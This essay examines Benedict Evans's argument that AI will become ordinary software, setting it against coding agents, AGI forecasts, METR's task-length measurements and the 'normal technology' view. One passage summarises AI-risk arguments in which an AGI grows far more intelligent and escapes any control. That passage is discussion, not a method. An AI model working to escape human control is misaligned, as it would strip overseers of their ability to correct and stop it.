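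The typical big American company has 350 to 450 separate subscription apps, and nearly all of them do something that its staff could in theory do in Excel or by email. When people mocked AI start-ups as "thin GPT wrappers", meaning that they added little to somebody else's model, Evans answered that each of those 400 apps is "a thin SQL wrapper", SQL being the standard language for querying a database. His example was Everlaw, which helps lawyers search through the documents in a case. Andreessen Horowitz invested in it while he worked there. Technically, Everlaw is a database with a system for managing users and files, but lawyers pay for it because it solves a lawyer's problem and comes with a support team. The database comparison is the best support for his thesis, because databases became infrastructure and a great many companies made money building on them.

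Battelle (2026), in *AI Is Just (Currently Bad) Software*, also rejects the idea that the software industry is finished, but partly because AI is unreliable and handles complicated tasks poorly. That argument gets weaker as models improve. Evans's argument doesn't depend on the models being bad, since he already assumes that code will cost almost nothing.

### Agents that do the whole task

People built databases and earlier machine learning into programs, and the programs did the work. An AI agent can take a goal, decide on the steps, write the code it needs and carry out the task. It might replace the program instead of becoming part of it, in which case calling it "just software" would be accurate but would leave out this difference.

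Geoffrey Litt, a software researcher whom Willison quoted in January 2025, argued that developers sell the same app to everyone because code has always been expensive. If code became a hundred times cheaper, there would be much less reason to do this, and people could own tools that fitted them. David Crawshaw, a programmer, described a case of this in *Eight more months of agents* (2026). The payments company Stripe sells Sigma, which lets customers query their payment records with the help of a built-in LLM. Crawshaw found the LLM poor, so he had his own agent copy all his account data into a database on his computer. The agent now answers his questions far better than Sigma can. Evans's thesis implies that the value should have been in Stripe's product, but this customer got more from a general agent and the raw data.

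Anand, who writes that "Agents ARE the new software", has OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, classify his expense receipts. Codex writes a reusable program for the job, runs it, and changes the code when an unfamiliar kind of receipt turns up. In 2024 Evans used expenses as his example of a job where nobody would say they were asking the AI.

Evans came closest to a reply in September 2026, in *AI, tools and transformation*. He fairly describes the opposing view that a model can make the tool or simply do the task, so companies could automate far more with far less software. He thinks this view appeals to people in Silicon Valley because they build tools. A very good divorce lawyer spends the day thinking about cases and clients, not about what great legal software would do. Even someone who sees the problem may have to change how 500 people in five departments work, and no one employee can do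 that by asking a model.

Evans then places a company's work on a range from improvised to institutionalised. A firm that hires ten graduates a year can manage with email and a shared spreadsheet, but PwC, which hires 3,000 to 4,000, uses dedicated software. Once many people do a task constantly and in the same way, and money and risk are involved, the company needs audit, security, maintenance and somebody accountable. Chatbots join Excel and email at the improvised end. Some tasks will move from existing apps to chatbots, and others from chatbots to new apps. Evans writes that AI "creates new choices and moves the thresholds", but companies still have to decide where on the range each task belongs.

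This deals well with Crawshaw and Anand, who both build tools to work on their own records, where a mistake mostly affects only them. It is less convincing about what agents might do later. A company can hold the supplier of an agent to account as easily as the supplier of an app, and an agent can follow a fixed procedure and keep a log. Evans also suggested to Thompson that an LLM with access to a company's emails, calendars and meeting notes might show what everyone was actually working on. That could help with noticing the problem, which he considers the hardest part. He conceded in the same interview that AI may change what software is, and called that possibility "weird, fuzzy, speculative".

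His reply is also mostly about who will make and sell software. He could be right that companies will keep buying hundreds of apps and still be wrong about jobs, if agents in those apps do most of the work.

### Crypto, VR and technologies that don't work

The joke applies to a technology only "once it works", so it doesn't help predict whether crypto or VR will work. Evans doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from how he uses the phrase. His May 2025 deck listed crypto and VR under "Dreams for 2030", along with robotics and quantum computing, and placed generative AI in 2025. He had to judge that LLMs worked before he could predict that they would become ordinary, and he based that judgement on the evidence about products, use and spending.

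People stop talking about a technology when they have absorbed it or given up on it. In 2026 hardly anyone was excited about databases, for the first reason, or the metaverse, for the second. Evans told Thompson that February that they could have said everything there was to say about VR and smart glasses five years earlier. He also said Meta was spending about $20 billion a year with "nothing to show for it", a description he called unfair but true.

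Crypto could still become just software, as databases did, if the quiet work on financial infrastructure leads banks to settle payments on blockchains that their customers never hear about. By Evans's own reasoning, though, it might then no longer count as crypto.

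## Why he resists claims about AGI, and the case against him

Evans's forecast that AI will become ordinary software could fail if somebody built AGI, which might do most paid work itself instead of giving people better tools. He has never called that impossible, but he argues that nobody knows what general intelligence is or how close anyone is to building it. He made this argument most fully in his May 2024 essay *Ways to think about AGI*.

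### The argument of May 2024

People have imagined thinking machines for as long as they have had computers. Evans's grandfather, who wrote science fiction as Murray Leinster, published a story in 1946 about a networked home computer that starts helpfully answering any question, including how to rob a bank. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. LLMs set off another wave of excitement, and some scientists who had thought AGI was decades away began saying it might be near.

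Evans replies that these scientists have no theory for predicting when AGI will arrive. They can describe the neurons in a brain and the tokens in a model, but they can't say what general intelligence is, why people have more of it than dogs, or how people or dogs differ from crows. They also don't know why LLMs work so well or how much better they can get. Experts who disagree about whether AGI is close are relying on instinct.

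Evans thinks surveying many experts about AGI doesn't help, because the average only describes how uncertain they feel. He argues that a survey of theologians wouldn't establish the nature of God either. He also compares averaging expert forecasts to bundling sub-prime mortgages and selling them as AAA bonds. This comparison is better than he makes it sound, because bundling loans reduces risk if they fail independently, and the bonds went wrong because so many borrowers defaulted together. Averaging forecasts similarly cancels out individual mistakes but not a mistake that everybody shares.

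Evans makes a different objection to arguments that AGI would be dangerous. He thinks some of them work like the eleventh-century theologian Anselm's argument that God, defined as the greatest conceivable being, must exist because existing is greater than not existing. They define AGI as a new life form equal to people in every way, then assume that more computing power would make it far more intelligent and that it could escape any control. These assumptions already contain the conclusion that AGI would be dangerous. A real AGI might be a hundred times more intelligent than a person, or faster but no more intelligent, or useful but no cleverer than a dog.

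Evans's preferred analogy is the Apollo programme. NASA's engineers had theories of gravity and of rockets, and they knew what would happen if they made a rocket 25% bigger and how far away the Moon was. Isaac Newton could have done the sums from the specifications. AI developers keep making their models bigger and seem to be getting close, but they can't do the equivalent sums. On whether they will get there, Evans writes, "Maybe, yes!" Some people answer that the theory can come later, as Newton came after Galileo. Evans accepts that observers can see the rocket going up, but says they still can't plot people and ChatGPT on a chart and draw a line to the date when ChatGPT will reach the level of people.

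He concludes that by default AI will become more software and more automation, though he describes this as "the answer I prefer myself." He says it will cause pain and scandals on the way, as software did when the British Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system and prosecuted hundreds of innocent branch managers.

The essay also contains several concessions. AGI doesn't seem to break any law of physics. Leading scientists have been wrong before, which is a reason to hesitate but doesn't show that they are wrong now. Some companies warn about AGI to keep competitors out, but many people who worry about it are sincere. The Apollo analogy is flawed because a failed Moon landing could not have ended humanity.

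Two months later, in *The AI summer*, Evans allowed that the "AI maximalists might be right" and that LLMs might absorb most existing software and automate huge new classes of work by themselves. New technologies usually follow an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep rise and then a levelling off. He wrote that this one could be the first to follow a J-curve and keep rising, but "not this year".

### From the iPhone to "radical uncertainty"

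When Evans called AI the biggest thing since the iPhone in the Farnam Street interview, he was disagreeing with people who compare it to electricity, the industrial revolution or computing as a whole. His "base case" is that the industry will build everything new around AI for 10 or 15 years, and then something else will follow. Later, in Lenny's Newsletter's *A rational conversation on where AI is actually going*, he compared AI to the internet or mobile, again with the qualification that it is only as big as that. The internet and the iPhone are hardly the same size, so he is judging what kind of change AI is rather than measuring it. According to traeai's *Where AI Is Headed*, an automated summary of that conversation, Evans still held that there is no theory of intelligence or of how models improve. He added that AI would reshape the next decade even if the models stopped improving tomorrow.

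His slides have changed more than his interviews. In the May 2025 deck, Evans quoted Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had said in February that "the final race to AGI is afoot", and put Minsky's failed forecast a few slides later. Under the heading "this is Something, but it might be Everything", he described two conversations about AI, one about building models and deploying software and the other about transforming humanity. Near the end, he proposed that the answer to every question about AI is either that it will work like every other platform shift or that no one knows.

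Evans organised his May 2026 deck around capital, deployment and change. The term AGI doesn't appear in the text of the slides. The deck also omits the 2025 slide on which he had added a question mark after generative AI and allowed that the change could be a lot bigger. Instead he showed the familiar row of platforms with a "memo to 25-year-olds" that each had looked totally different at the time. On the last slide of advice he told readers to "presume radical uncertainty".

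It is odd that he dropped the possibility that AI is more than a platform shift after a year in which the models had improved so much. He may have been thinking of his audience, since most companies have to decide what to do with the AI they can already buy. But radical uncertainty ought to include that possibility, and a reader of the 2026 slides could easily miss it. *Presentations* lists a later deck, *AI Questions*, which he gave in November 2026 at Slush, a start-up conference in Helsinki. The several decks before it were all called *AI eats the world*. The new title suits his advice but doesn't show whether his view of AGI has changed.

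### Whether ignorance supports his default

If nobody knows how far away AGI is, it could be near or far. Evans concludes that AI will be "more software" by also relying on the record of earlier waves of AI, which all became that or came to nothing. That record is some evidence, but it covers only a handful of cases, and he warns in the same essay against inferring present errors from past ones. He also can't know, without a theory, that LLMs resemble the earlier systems in the ways that matter. His argument is a good one against anyone who is sure that AGI is coming, but it applies equally to anyone who is sure that AI is only as big as the iPhone.

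The default is easier to defend as a working assumption. A company choosing software for the next three years can't do much to plan for AGI and loses little by assuming it won't arrive. But for governments, even a modest chance of a disaster can justify spending money to prevent it. Evans asks, "if you can't know, do you worry, or shrug?" He points out that meteorites could destroy mankind and "we're not really looking for them". NASA has been searching for large near-Earth asteroids since the 1990s, and in 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small one and changed its orbit. His example therefore counts against shrugging, because people do take precautions against a disaster they can't date.

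Evans also doubts that anyone could stop AGI, because open models are spreading, chips will get cheaper, and "you can't ban mathematics". Over several decades he may be right. But he notes that LLMs for now need a lot of expensive chips, of which Nvidia had sold $47.5 billion in 12 months. Spending has grown enormously since. As long as the strongest models need spending on that scale, governments have only a few companies to regulate. Even a delay would be useful if researchers used it to make the systems safer.

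In *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, Dubach responds to Evans by name. He at first found Evans's framing "fascinating but incomplete" and was frustrated that Evans wouldn't settle the uncertainty, but he ended by calling this the intellectually honest position. Dubach also adds an argument that Evans could use: if AGI arrived by 2028, several companies would probably have it within months of each other, competition would push prices down, and the gains would go to the firms that used it. This is plausible for profits, but AGI could still affect jobs or safety more than the smartphone did, and its effect on jobs might be greater if several suppliers sold it cheaply.

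### Measurements and forecasts

Developers could already make some of the calculations that Evans thought impossible. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that it had predicted the finished model's error rate at guessing the next piece of text from much smaller models, trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also forecast how often the model would solve a set of coding problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It found some other abilities hard to predict. Engineers therefore had some idea of what would happen if they made a model bigger, but neither forecast measures how close a model is to general intelligence, which is what Evans needs to know.

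METR, an organisation that tests AI models, came closer to drawing the chart that he said nobody could draw. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to models. They measured a task's length by how long a person needed to complete it, and estimated the length at which each model would succeed half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about 50 minutes by early 2025. By late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

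Researchers can therefore plot people and models on the same chart, at least for this kind of work, and extend the trend line. Evans is still right that the line doesn't give a date for AGI, because no task length marks the point where a model becomes as intelligent as a person. In his analogy, METR has measured how fast the rocket is climbing but not the distance to the Moon. METR's tasks also have clear goals and a score at the end, unlike much of what people do at work.

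The word "AGI" is as loose as Evans says. In January 2026, less than a year after Brin spoke of a race to reach AGI, Sloan (2026) declared in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* that it had already arrived, because the models were now general. But forecasters can avoid the word by asking when AI will be able to do a particular job, and the job that matters most is AI research. If AI could do that, progress might speed up in a way it did not during any earlier platform shift. Better computers helped engineers design better computers, but the engineers still had to do most of the thinking.

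In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts sharply earlier. The update's forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

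Others took the same possibility seriously that month. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz (2026) counted a METR report on the acceleration of AI research among the week's three big stories. A week later, in *AI #195*, he wrote that we might have superintelligent AI researchers within a year if trends continued, but added, "We also might not." That is close to Evans's answer about the rocket, though Mowshowitz finds the pace frightening.

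This is the most serious challenge to Evans, because it doesn't rely on a definition of AGI and so his comparison with Anselm doesn't apply. It's far from conclusive, since speeding up researchers is much less than replacing them, and forecasters who change their dates this much in one update may well have to change them again. But even the bottom of their range is a one-in-three chance of something much bigger than the iPhone by the end of 2027. Evans would need a better reason than "we don't know" to put the chance far lower.

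Recent forecasting errors are also evidence against his default. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting other events, were among the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

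Todd's findings partly support Evans, since so many forecasters were wrong in the same direction that averaging their forecasts could not have corrected the error. But the findings are also awkward for him, because company leaders, whose motives he distrusts, were only slightly too optimistic. Evans used Minsky's 1970 mistake as a reason to hesitate before believing that AGI is near, and by the same reasoning these newer mistakes are a reason to hesitate before believing that it's far off.

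The most striking example of what the models can now do is in mathematics. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reported that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Dubach had doubted that LLMs could really reason or plan over long stretches, and this result removes most of that doubt, at least in mathematics.

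The proof fits Evans's own account of AI better than it might seem to, because he expects AI to automate work that people can check at scale, and a proof that a computer can check is a very clear example. Most work is harder to check. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin found the year's evidence less decisive than it first looked, partly because models still struggled with complicated tasks in the real world. Researchers have tried to measure this with simulated vending machines, and with a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin considers the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. If that gap stays wide, AI could surpass every mathematician and still leave most jobs to people.

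### Capability and deployment

Even if the gap closes, companies may take a long time to use what the models can do. Evans made this argument in *The AI summer*, where he called people who fear AI catastrophe naive, partly because they ignore this delay. It took more than 20 years for 20% of American retail to move online. After 25 years, cloud computing handled only about a third of large companies' work. ChatGPT had been out for less time than a typical big company took to buy software, and 30% of the technology chiefs in a Morgan Stanley survey didn't expect to deploy any AI before 2026.

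Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make the fullest case of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slower process of people and institutions changing how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. An AI tool for spotting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

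Evans's own essay lacks a reason to expect gradual change that doesn't depend on ignorance, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives him one. But it doesn't support his judgement of scale. They count electricity as a normal technology, while Evans told Parrish that AI was smaller than electricity. On their view, AI could transform the whole economy and still be normal if the change took decades.

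Their argument is strongest for hospitals, banks and government departments, and weakest for the AI labs. A lab can use a new model in its own research without waiting for a sales cycle or a regulator, and its staff already know how to use it. Slow adoption elsewhere would not stop AI from improving quickly at the labs, and it would do little to protect the public from a model that was dangerous before anyone bought it.
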